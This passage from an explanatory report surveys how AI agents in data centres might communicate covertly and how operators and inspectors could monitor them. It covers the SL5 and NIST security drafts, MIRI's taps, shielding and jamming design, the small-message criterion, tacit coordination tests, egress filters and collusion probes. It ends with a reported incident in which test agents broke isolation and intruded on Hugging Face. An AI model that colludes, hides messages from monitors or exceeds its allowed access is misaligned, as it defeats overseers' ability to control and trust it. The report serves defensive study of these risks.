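The operator would have to set the limit at about 0.012 bits per second to make the short message take a whole day. The enclave could then send only 125 characters a day, so there would be little point in running a model in it.

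The limit therefore protects weights but does not stop coordination, and Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that it does. It also doesn't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a millisecond to send out, which is one reason the draft requires accelerators to keep their keys in separate protected storage. A new training method that fits on three pages would take less than a tenth of a second.

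The draft limits the data leaving an enclave but sets no similar limit on the data entering it, and agents inside the same enclave can exchange as much as its internal network allows. The limit also applies only to the network connection. If a radio channel as fast as the one in *BitJabber* operated alongside that connection, the 93 days would fall to about 71, so the limit also depends partly on the shielded racks.

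When a company trains one model at several sites, the sites normally exchange far more data than the rate limit would allow. Thiergart and colleagues require larger transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives. They mention a daily exchange of drives as a speculative way to train across sites, but acknowledge that this may turn out to be infeasible. The drives are a weak point in preventing covert communication, as USB drives were in the real attacks on air-gapped networks. No rate limit applies to them, and a one-terabyte drive could carry eight billion messages of 1,000 bits.

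### Effects on oversight

A model that answers many agents at once may produce more text than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, two of which affect oversight.

One security measure is to remove the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI found very useful for monitoring, and let only the answer leave the enclave. A company that does this should run its monitor inside the enclave, where it can still read the reasoning.

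The other option is to send out only high-level plans for experiments and have less capable models on the wider network carry them out. Schroeder de Witt objects to limits on leaked bits because capable agents can do a lot of harm with very few. That objection seems especially strong here, since a few hundred words from one model could determine what many agents do for days.

The limit does make complete logging much easier. If the model is inside the enclave and its tools are outside, every instruction it sends to a tool must cross the boundary. At 1 megabit per second, a year of traffic comes to about 4 terabytes, which an operator can easily store. The Foundation's doubts about monitoring concern the links between chips, which are much faster. Even if an operator recorded everything that left the enclave, an agent could still hide a message in an ordinary answer, as Lampson's service could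 hide one in a bill.

### What version 0.1 leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues publish a list of questions they haven't settled, and several of them affect how well agents in different enclaves are separated.

The draft standards leave open whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. If separate racks are enough, two enclaves could stand side by side and warm each other's air. Separate buildings would eliminate this heat channel and the short-range magnetic channels, but companies would need more buildings and longer cables.

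There is also no settled way to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several Red Zones share. This matters because shielded racks don't stop signals carried by current or heat.

The draft also doesn't settle whether shielded racks should meet the full NSA specification or a weaker one. If the final standard accepted 60 dB of attenuation instead of 100 dB, for instance, 10,000 times as much signal power would get through. The draft also leaves open which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone belongs to and what the limit on outbound data should be.

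The largest omission is specific measures against misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that such models might sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of the company, and they call this a distinct form of insider threat. They leave these measures to later versions because the defences overlap substantially with those against hostile states.

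That argument is reasonable for theft, since a model trying to send out its own weights faces the same outbound limit as a spy. It is much less convincing for coordination between agents, because most of the draft's physical measures, like the TEMPEST rules they draw on, protect the outer boundary. Which parts of ICD 705 apply also depends on whether a company wants to prevent only theft or also sabotage and what the draft calls "autonomy threats".

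The SL5 Task Force does not seem to have published a later version. An online edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was last updated on 4 June but is still version 0.1, with 43 controls. The Task Force's *Open Questions* contains the same unsettled points as the March draft. The undated *SL5 Control Catalog* gives some sign of what may come next, as it offers "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional assumption, although two of the other options are still placeholders.

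The team also plans to build a prototype data centre with leading AI companies and to publish AI705, an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. A July 2026 workshop agenda published by NIST (2026) lists a talk on AI705 by Luis Cosio of the Task Force. The talk's subjects include emanation protection, so AI705 may settle some of the questions about shielding.

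### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST published its own draft on 27 July 2026, as Special Publication 800-239. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, lists the main threats and makes basic recommendations. It is meant as groundwork for later guidelines, so it is less specific than the SL5 draft and sets no figures for shielding or data rates. The comment period ended on 25 September, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version yet.

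Several of the threats involve customers, or tenants, who share hardware. Guo and Tomlinson warn of side-channel attacks, data leaking from one tenant to another, and attacks through power or heat. They also mention that if a GPU's memory isn't cleared properly after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what is left in it. Two cooperating agents that took turns on the same GPU could use this leftover data as a storage channel. But the NIST draft treats these as threats to one tenant from another and does not discuss communication among a single company's agents.

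Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as "insiders", along with employees, contractors and administrators, because the agents act autonomously. Insiders might steal a model, corrupt training data or sabotage a system. To counter these threats, Guo and Tomlinson recommend checking every request, whoever makes it, and requiring human approval for critical actions. Neither measure would reveal two agents signalling to each other through the timing of permitted work.

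Guo and Tomlinson also advise operators to watch communication between processes for unusual patterns. When agents call AI models inside the data centre, their requests can pass through a gateway, which the operator should monitor closely. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that the size and speed of AI data centres make monitoring, logging and real-time anomaly detection very difficult.

Guo and Tomlinson suggest limiting how fast data can flow into and out of some high-security centres. A limit on incoming data would slow large deliveries to an agent, but a short instruction would still arrive almost at once.

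One threat in the NIST draft, an attack on a server's management controller, matters for the heat channel, although Guo and Tomlinson don't make the connection. The controller lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely, and it works independently of the server's operating system. It records temperature, power draw and fan speed, so an agent that broke into it would have the readings it needs to receive a signal through heat, even if the operator had blocked them in the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson report that researchers have found serious weaknesses in these controllers, including some that give an attacker full remote access.

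The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain to another initiative, so it does not address most of the physical channels between separate machines.

It may also become harder to keep agents away from power and cooling systems. NIST's workshop agenda includes a talk on AI agents that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy use together. An agent with that job can change the temperature, and the operator can't withhold temperature readings because the agent needs them. The operator could still log every setting the agent changes and keep its readings from other agents.

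## A proposal to monitor every link in an untrusted data centre

The SL5 and NIST drafts assume that the company running a data centre wants it to be secure, which may not be true under an arms-control agreement. If two rival states agreed to deploy only AI models that both had approved, each would want evidence of what the other's chips were doing, and the chips' owner might be the one smuggling data in and out.

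*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Cankaya examines whether inspectors could tap all the traffic of an AI cluster belonging to a state that may cheat, or whether the state could get data past the taps. He expects the inspectors to have the advantage in a guarded building, provided that they tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits per second.

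### How network taps work

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, the simplest tap is a splitter made by fusing two glass cores, so that some of the light continues to its destination and the rest goes to a recorder. The splitter contains no software, and both sides can check it under a microscope. An active tap receives the whole signal and sends out a new copy, so it can clean the traffic but adds some delay. Passive splitters don't work on copper cables, which connect many machines within a rack, so a tap there needs complex electronics.

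In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026), Cankaya estimated that taps on the fibres leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the links inside it would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% and would probably have to record random samples, because there is too much traffic to capture in full.

In its example design, the MIRI proposal taps only the links that cross the boundary of a pod, a group of eight racks with 576 GPUs. GPUs inside the pod can exchange any data without passing a tap. This is acceptable if inspectors only want to know what the pod as a whole is computing, but it is much less useful to an operator who wants to know what two agents in the same pod tell each other. Boundaries around single racks would catch more but cost more.

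The owner would not let a rival read its customers' messages, so the taps send the inspectors only hashes of the data. Under the proposal in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), the owner keeps the traffic, and the inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random. For each one, the owner must send the matching data to a small isolated cluster in the owner's building, where computers supplied by each side rerun the model and compare the result with the record. Only a verdict leaves the cluster. If the data don't match the hash, the owner fails the check.

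A tapped link can still carry hidden information. To counter this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an active tap at the edge of the data centre that overwrites any part of a packet's header the sender could choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some header fields must be unpredictable for security. For these, the owner's device and the inspectors' device each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the tap combines the two so that neither side controls the result.

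The model's output text is much harder to clean. A rerun may differ slightly from the original because of rounding, so inspectors have to accept small deviations, and a cheater can hide information within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each write 2,000 tokens per second, the total is 40 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte of model weights in under three days. A single pod's share would be about 115,000 bits per second, 23 times a leak of 5,000 bits per second. Inspectors could bring the leak close to zero if they could reproduce every output exactly, but until then the permitted link may leak more than all the physical paths around it.

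### An adversary who loses if caught once

The MIRI study assumes a covert adversary, a kind of opponent that the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced in 2007. Defenders of secrets usually have the harder job because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, but a covert adversary has a lot to lose from being caught and will cheat only where it can do so safely. A plausible example is a state that has signed an agreement and wants others to keep to it.

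Such a state has no reason to cheat if

q × L > G

where q is the probability of detection, L is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain. If inspectors catch 65% of attempts, the penalty only has to be about one and a half times the gain. If they catch 1%, it has to be a hundred times the gain. The inspectors therefore don't need a perfect barrier, and every extra way of detecting a violation makes cheating less attractive. They can also keep the sensitivity of their sensors secret, so that the owner never knows how faint a signal would be safe.

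The argument has weak points, some of which Cankaya acknowledges. A state can build a copy of the monitoring system, practise on it in private and then use only the tricks that work. An alarm also doesn't prove guilt. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory or an error in the checking software. An owner who could blame every alarm on a malfunction would face few consequences when caught, but the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how an investigation would determine the cause, but has not worked out a procedure.

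### Paths around the taps and hidden transmitters

MIRI lists the ways a signal could bypass the taps. It could travel through the air as radio or light, or through an undeclared fibre. Sound can pass through air, solid structures and cooling water, and electrical signals can pass through power cables and the same water. A person could also carry something in or out.

Cankaya argues that the number of such paths is finite and that a defence can cover them all, but calls this a strong claim and asks readers to look for gaps. Lampson was less hopeful about computer systems. Physical paths may be easier to list, since only a few kinds of signal can cross a room. But Cankaya deliberately leaves out heat and slow magnetic fields, because they carry too few bits to matter at the leak rate accepted in the study.

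Unlike the software in most of the air-gap experiments, the state in this study can install purpose-built hardware. It might hide a transmitter inside a server, or even inside a component, where an ordinary inspector would miss it. Special hardware can also be much faster. The study cites laboratory devices that sent hundreds of thousands of bits per second through air as ultrasound, whereas the computer loudspeaker in *SmartAttack* sent 5 to 50. Radio can be fast without special hardware at the sending end, as *BitJabber* showed with ordinary memory.

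### Four layers of defence

Inspectors first look for equipment that has no reason to be there. AI computers have no legitimate use for ultrasonic transmitters, for example, and one that works through air is hard to hide because it must be exposed to the air. For a deeper inspection, they compare X-rays of a component with those of a known good one, or take the component apart.

The second layer weakens any signal that remains. The example design encloses each pod in sheet metal, puts more metal between the racks, and runs pipes, cables and air through ducts with at least two right-angled bends. Filters on the power cables block fast signals. Air gaps and soft mounts interrupt vibration. The cooling water falls through open air into a transparent tank to break the signal path through the water. The study also suggests placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter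 if anyone drilled up from a tunnel.

Where signals could still get through, the inspectors add noise. A radio jammer inside the enclosure can emit noise far stronger than the racks' normal emissions without harming the electronics, and the metal walls contain most of that noise. The noise has to be random so that a receiver can't predict it and subtract it.

The inspectors' own sensors form the fourth layer. Jamming would normally drown out the signals these sensors are meant to detect, but the inspectors control the noise. They can switch the jammer off too briefly for a transmitter to react, or they can supply the sensor with the exact noise pattern to subtract, while the owner's receiver still gets the full noise. Subtraction has already reduced interference by 39 dB, a factor of about 8,000, in ordinary radio equipment.

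### The bound on a hidden signal

The four layers come together in the Shannon–Hartley formula. Let P be the strongest signal that a hidden transmitter can send without an inspector or a sensor noticing it. Attenuation leaves a fraction a of that signal, and the inspectors add noise of power J. The signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver is then at most aP/J, so the capacity of a band B hertz wide is

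C ≤ B log₂(1 + aP/J)

Suppose that the inspectors want to hold a band of 1 gigahertz (a billion hertz) to 1 kilobit per second. C/B is then one millionth, and the formula requires

aP/J ≤ 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

This is about −62 dB, so the noise has to be around 1.4 million times as strong as what is left of the signal. If walls and filters weaken the signal by 40 dB, the noise has to exceed the original signal by the remaining 22 dB, a factor of about 160.

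When the signal is this weak, the formula simplifies to C ≈ 1.44 B × aP/J. If the noise is spread evenly over the band, J grows in proportion to B, and B cancels out. A sender therefore gains nothing by spreading a fixed amount of power over more frequencies, as long as the noise covers all of them. However, the inspectors need twice the noise power to cover twice the band.

P is the least certain quantity in the formula because it depends on what the inspectors and their sensors would miss, which nobody can measure without a realistic test. MIRI's figure of −62 dB is a target, and the study gives no measurements showing that a real pod would meet it.

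The formula also treats attenuation and noise as separate gains, which is right only if the wall weakens the signal more than the noise. That is true for a signal entering the enclosure, and for one crossing the metal between two jammed racks. If the jammer is inside the enclosure and the receiver is outside, the wall weakens the signal and the noise alike, and only the background noise outside adds to the protection. An outgoing signal might therefore need noise on both sides of the wall.

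Each path has a separate bound, and the total leak is the sum across all paths. Power filters, for example, let slow signals through. MIRI estimates that with filters alone, the 64 power cables of a pod could together leak between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. Added noise is meant to reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, the cables would still leak 3,200 bits per second in total, which would use most of a limit of 5,000.

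### Inspecting a sample

Nobody can take apart every server in a large data centre, so inspectors would choose some at random. If a fraction p of the devices have hidden hardware and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of the devices has been altered, n random checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When one device in ten has been altered, ten checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and 29 checks raise this to 95%. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of altered devices and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If 1% of devices have been altered, about 300 random checks find at least one of them 95% of the time, whether there are 10,000 devices or a million.

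The formula gives a much lower chance of detection when only a few devices are altered. Ten checks would have a 1% chance of finding a single altered device among a thousand. If inspectors checked a new sample every month for five years and the device stayed in place, their chance would rise to about 45%. Whether that is enough depends on how much one transmitter can achieve. A state running a secret project on thousands of GPUs might need hidden links in many pods, which would raise its risk of being caught, but one transmitter could be enough to send out a password.

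Each check also has to find any hidden hardware that is present. If inspectors miss half of the altered devices they check, the chance of detection in the first example falls from 65% to 40%. Cankaya is unsure whether inspectors could find hardware that an expert had hidden deep inside a component. The best answer may be to take devices off the site and examine them destructively, because inspectors then have practically unlimited time.

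### The cost and the tolerated leak

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 for a pod of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, this is roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the monitored equipment. Power filters are probably the largest expense, and their price is hard to predict because manufacturers now make most of them to order and partly by hand.

The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could easily cost more than the parts. Destroying ten racks in a single inspection would cost $40 million, as much as the parts for 270 to 1,100 pods. The estimate also seems to cover only pods that answer users' requests. Training requires much faster links between pods. Removing any hidden modulation from the light on these links, by converting it to an electrical signal and back, would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of the servers. For a $32 million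 pod, even 1% would be $320,000, more than twice the highest figure in the estimate.

These prices are possible only because the proposal tolerates a small leak. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about three and a half years. Cankaya also considers such rates useless for ordinary training across several pods, which needs constant heavy traffic between them.

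The limit seems to apply to each rack or pod. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 350 pods, and if each leaked a different part of the model at 5 kilobits per second, the whole model would leak in under four days. That would require hidden hardware in every pod, which the inspectors would almost certainly find, so limiting the leak depends on the inspections as well as on the walls and the noise.

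Cankaya and colleagues raise a harder objection in their own work on the edge device. They call very slow channels "inherently offense-dominant" and consider it futile to try to stop every bit. They worry about a secret computation inside the data centre whose result is short enough to leak through such a channel. To detect that, inspectors would have to account for how much computing the chips are doing, as well as what leaves them.

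### Tests and replies since 2025

The study came from a three-week research sprint. Cankaya built no prototype, and nobody seems to have tested the complete design since. The June follow-up lists what is still missing, including a power filter suitable for mass production, a demonstration that inspectors can listen through their own jamming, and an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. It also calls for a red team, a group paid to act as the cheater by trying to run a secret workload on monitored machines and get the results out. Without such a trial, it is hard to say whether 5 kilobits per second is a safe limit even for the study's own purpose.

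Network taps are further developed than the defences around them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) mentions prototypes by Ulyssean in 2025 and the engineering firm Amodo in 2026. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines taps with reruns of the model on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Cankaya and colleagues had not built their device when they presented it in 2026.

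Taps are one of six ways to verify an agreement that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compiled from the literature and 18 expert interviews in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The others are security features in the chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one of the six could detect violations without the others, but expect that it will be possible to evade the technical ones until research advances substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews can help expose hidden hardware, because somebody has to design and install it, but not software that sends a signal without anyone telling it to.

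Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler idea: limit how much data servers exchange, without reading any of it. Between two servers with two GPUs each, training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, while answering text requests needed about 10 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second clearly separated the two workloads. With a training method designed to communicate infrequently, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still far above the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an owner could easily fake their software's readings and that physical side channels could bypass the limit.

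In the comments on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, one reader argued that exact reruns would force owners to freeze all their software, making monitored computing slow and expensive. Cankaya replied that most software for running models already gives identical results under identical conditions. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them. The reader also thought a cheater could hide among false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya's paper doesn't fully answer this objection, because it hasn't settled how inspectors would investigate alarms.

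Another commenter asked what happens if the owner is honest but the AI model cheats. Deterrence works only on an adversary that cares about what happens after it is caught, and "a misaligned model may not be playing an iterated game". An operator can shut a model down, but that may not deter a model that expects to be replaced next month anyway or that needs to succeed only once.

### Agents on standard servers

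Unlike the state in this study, agents on standard servers can't hide hardware. They have to use what the server already contains, which includes many possible transmitters but few receivers. Inspectors could therefore skip the search for transmitters and check only that nobody has added a receiver.

The operator is also in a better position than a foreign inspector. It owns the building, chooses the software and is allowed to read its own traffic, so it needs neither hashes nor an isolated cluster that both sides trust. A tap at the edge of a pod could store all the traffic that passes through it. For 576 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second, that would be about 20 terabytes a day, mostly because the usual streaming format adds about 200 bytes of overhead to every token.

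But agents need far fewer bits than a state that wants to steal a model or train one in secret. The table shows what the noise would have to achieve in a 1-gigahertz band at different limits.

| Tolerated leak | Signal relative to noise | 70-billion-parameter model | A 1,000-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | −22 dB | 16 hours | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 5 kilobits per second | −55 dB | 3.5 years | 0.2 seconds |
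| 1 kilobit per second | −62 dB | 18 years | 1 second |
| 1 bit per second | −92 dB | 18,000 years | 17 minutes |
| 0.01 bits per second | −112 dB | 1.8 million years | 28 hours |

Every tenfold reduction in the leak takes another 10 dB of attenuation or noise. An operator would have to go far beyond the last row of the table to slow a short message as much as the MIRI limit slows the theft of a model. Long before that, the slow channels that the study sets aside would matter more than radio. MIRI's design has no defence against a heat channel like the one in *BitWhisper*, which is about two million times slower than the 5 kilobits per second that the design tolerates but needs no added receiver.

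Cankaya sets a much stricter limit for one part of the system, the isolated cluster in which the two sides rerun the model. The inspectors' own programmable machines process the owner's weights and customer data there, so a leak of even a few bits could be serious. Cankaya thinks this limit is practical because the cluster might be as small as three racks, which people can guard much more closely than a whole data centre.

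## What short messages mean for the oversight of AI agents

At the leak rate that MIRI's design tolerates, stealing a large model would take years, but leaking a 1,000-bit message would take a fifth of a second. Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, objected to limits of this kind in *Covert Channels* (1994), long before anyone proposed them for AI. They argued that capacity describes how fast a channel carries very long messages, so it is a poor measure of danger when the secret is short.

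### Channels with zero capacity

Their main example is a channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes one tick of a clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and the time keeps doubling, but every bit arrives correctly. The first n bits take 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0, as n grows without limit.

This channel delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks even though its capacity is zero, so a check of capacity alone would wrongly treat it as closed. If a tick lasts a millisecond, 10 bits take about a second and 40 bits about 35 years. Moskowitz and Kang also imagined a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards. It also has zero capacity, but it could leak a 64-bit encryption key in that first tick.

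Real channels can behave a little like this. Wu and colleagues built one on Amazon's cloud that ran at 344 bits per second until the scheduler throttled it, so a short message could have got through first.

### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang wanted to supplement capacity analysis with a "small message criterion", which describes the leak a system's owner will tolerate by the length of the message in bits (n), the time it takes (τ), and the percentage fidelity with which it arrives (ρ). A 10-bit secret may matter if it gets out within a second but be worthless a week later. The owner can tighten these limits when the secrets become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang did not suggest values for them.

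Gligor's limit for session keys, published a year earlier, already included two of the three numbers, 64 bits and eight hours. The new one is fidelity, and how much a leak needs depends on the message. If a 256-bit key arrives with up to five wrong bits, a computer can quickly try all of the roughly nine billion possible corrections, so 98% fidelity is nearly as good as 100%. A yes-or-no answer that is right half the time is useless, because a guess does equally well.

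The table shows how long three short messages take to send if no errors occur. The Orange Book usually accepted channels slower than 1 bit per second and advised auditing channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. Guri's heat channel has a top speed of 8 bits per hour.

| Message | Bits | At 1 bit per second | At 0.1 bits per second | At 8 bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed yes or no | 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
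| One of 1,024 agreed options | 10 | 10 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 75 minutes |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 42 minutes 40 seconds | 32 hours |

A yes-or-no answer takes only one bit. To delay it for a day, an operator would have to keep the covert channel below about 0.000012 bits per second, which is about 86,000 times slower than the Orange Book's usual limit of one bit per second.

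Slowing a channel also slows honest work. Moskowitz and Kang calculated by how much for a database that accepts an update only if all 15 of its users approve. The system can obscure any signal hidden in the approvals by making each user refuse at random with probability p. An honest update then needs 1 / (1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average, which is about five if p is 10% and 211 if p is 30%.

They had more hope for their own laboratory's Data Pump, which bases its random delays on how quickly the receiving system has been responding. They say this makes even a small message very hard to send in a short time, and slows communication only a little when both systems respond at about the same pace. But the pump is for information that may flow in only one direction, and agents that work as a team usually need to write to each other.

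### Choosing which bit to leak

Schroeder de Witt's objection to caps on leaked bits is strongest when the harm depends on a single fact. His examples include whether a person is likely to default on a loan and whether someone meets a security-sensitive criterion. In such cases the full record may be thousands of bits long, but most of the damage comes from leaking a yes-or-no answer that fits in one bit.

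Information theory measures how much such a fact tells the receiver by its entropy. If a fact is true with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit. A fact that is true of one person in a hundred has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because a receiver who guessed that it was false would nearly always be right.

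According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender cannot choose strategically what to send, the two parties have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact, or the channel carries less than the entropy of the most harmful fact available. A limit on outbound data can meet the last condition when the secret is a set of model weights, but when it is a single yes or no, meeting the condition effectively means closing the channel.

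Shannon's theory has always allowed for this kind of data compression, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that the communication theory is old. He argues that engineers nonetheless often assume, without saying so, that a leak will be a more or less arbitrary sample of the data. He also expects better monitors to be of limited help, since they mostly improve the reading and narrowing of channels, which doesn't make the number of bits a reliable guide to the harm they could do. The note is a theoretical argument and doesn't estimate how often real agents could use such compression. A single bit is also useless unless both agents already know what it refers to. They could have agreed on that in earlier messages, which a log might contain, or each could have worked it out alone.

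### Matching choices without a message

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate can often still coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Suppose two people win a prize if they separately pick the same number from 1 to 100. Random picks would match about once in a hundred attempts, but people do far better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

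Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 language models on games of this type. They reused 28 questions that other researchers had put to groups of about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and asked each model each question 90 times, with the answers in three different orders. To score the results they used the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If n players take part and mⱼ of them choose option j, this is

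CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If seven of ten players choose one answer and the other three all choose a second, CI is (42 + 6) / 90, or 0.53. If the players chose at random from five possible answers, CI would be about 0.2.

The models matched one another more often than the people did when told simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as the people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than those in Nottingham, where the natural choice often depended on local culture. Asking them for the most culturally relevant answer raised their performance to the human level or above. Models from the same family matched one another substantially more often than models in a mixed group.

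Longer reasoning didn't help agents choose the same answer. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first answer on the list. Agents that fall back on this rule match only if they see the answers in the same order, so an operator could make matching harder by shuffling the list separately for each agent.

The main analysis covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are weaker than today's best. The games were also harmless, and nobody asked the models to deceive an overseer. Still, identical copies of a model may not need a focal point, because they will give almost the same output if they receive the same input and the operator has turned off the randomness in how they choose words.

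When one copy of a model writes code and another copy reviews it, both may let the same flaw pass, by design or by shared habit, without communicating. Shielding, noise and logs don't help in that case, because there is no signal to block or record.

### Hidden meaning in logged messages

A logged message can also carry a meaning that the monitor misses. Some recent defences are designed to reduce how much information messages can hide, and others check for signs of collusion inside the models.

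*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for everything an agent sends out. The filter removes variations in the text that have no legitimate use, standardises or rephrases the wording, and controls when messages leave. It alters images and sound unless they carry a digital signature from an approved source. Steps that lose no information run from the first day, while those that might damage a message can start in a trial mode that only observes.

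For each destination, the filter keeps an account of how many hidden bits the messages might contain. The account works like a bucket of tokens that refills at a fixed rate. If the bucket holds B bits and refills at R bits per second, the most that can pass in t seconds is

B + Rt

An operator can therefore choose B and R to satisfy a small message criterion. For example, with a bucket of 20 bits, R has to stay below about 0.008 bits per second to keep a 256-bit key from leaking within eight hours. This accounting is only as accurate as the filter's estimate of how much each message might hide. Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or not sending it.

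Metere tested the filter with 15 programs that hid known bits in text, images or sound, and calculated how much a receiver could still learn about those bits. The receiver could learn nothing wherever the filter could destroy the hidden content, and a small amount in one image-based case where removing it would have ruined the picture. The filter therefore works against 15 methods its designer knew about, but others might get through. Rephrasing could also cause problems in messages where the exact words matter, such as code or legal text.

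Colluding agents might also use a path that no filter covers. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell colluding agents from honest ones, and combined the scores of all the agents in a group. Their set of tests is called NARCBench.

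Rose and colleagues trained the probes on simulated committee discussions, then tested them on a card game whose transcripts were meant to reveal nothing. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On each of four open-weight models, the best method scored 0.99 or higher. Language models that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples. After seeing a few examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

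The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one set of such tests, run by other researchers, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding runs, and the probes' training on NARCBench carried over only partly.

There is also a statistical difficulty. A group of n agents contains 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible subgroups of two or more, which is 1,013 for ten agents, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every size of subgroup and strength of signal. A monitor that checks after every message also gets many chances to raise a false alarm. One remedy is to track Λ, the probability of the observations if agents are colluding divided by their probability if all are honest. For honest agents,

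P(Λ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With an alarm threshold of 100, at most 1% of honest runs would ever set off the alarm, however long they last, provided the monitor has an accurate model of honest behaviour.

In November, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) reported a more basic problem in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* In the NARCBench training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. The published type of probe did not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained on examples that included refusers scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the instruction was no longer in the agents' input.

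In Mohsin and Rahman's simulations, colluding agents share a private channel that the monitor can't see, so the tests are unusually relevant to covert channels. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the group's secret goal in the open discussion before the vote, so even a perfect log of that discussion would have held very little evidence. The best detector they could build from the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts when allowed false alarms in 1% of honest discussions.

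The other results are more encouraging. When agents were free to choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the activations seem to reflect the decision too. At the same false alarm rate, the probe caught 45% of attempts to collude. Probes also picked out agents whose secret goal came from training instead of an instruction, with an AUROC of 0.995.

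A monitor that caught 45% of collusion would still be hard to use. If one discussion in a thousand involved collusion, 100,000 discussions would produce 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Mohsin and Rahman also found that their guarantee on false alarms failed when the prompts were worded differently, though they could restore it. An operator that rents a model from another company usually cannot see the model's activations.

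### How oversight failed in 2026

In 2026, companies disclosed several serious incidents in which AI agents used ordinary routes. In July, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they communicated through a service they all used to install software.

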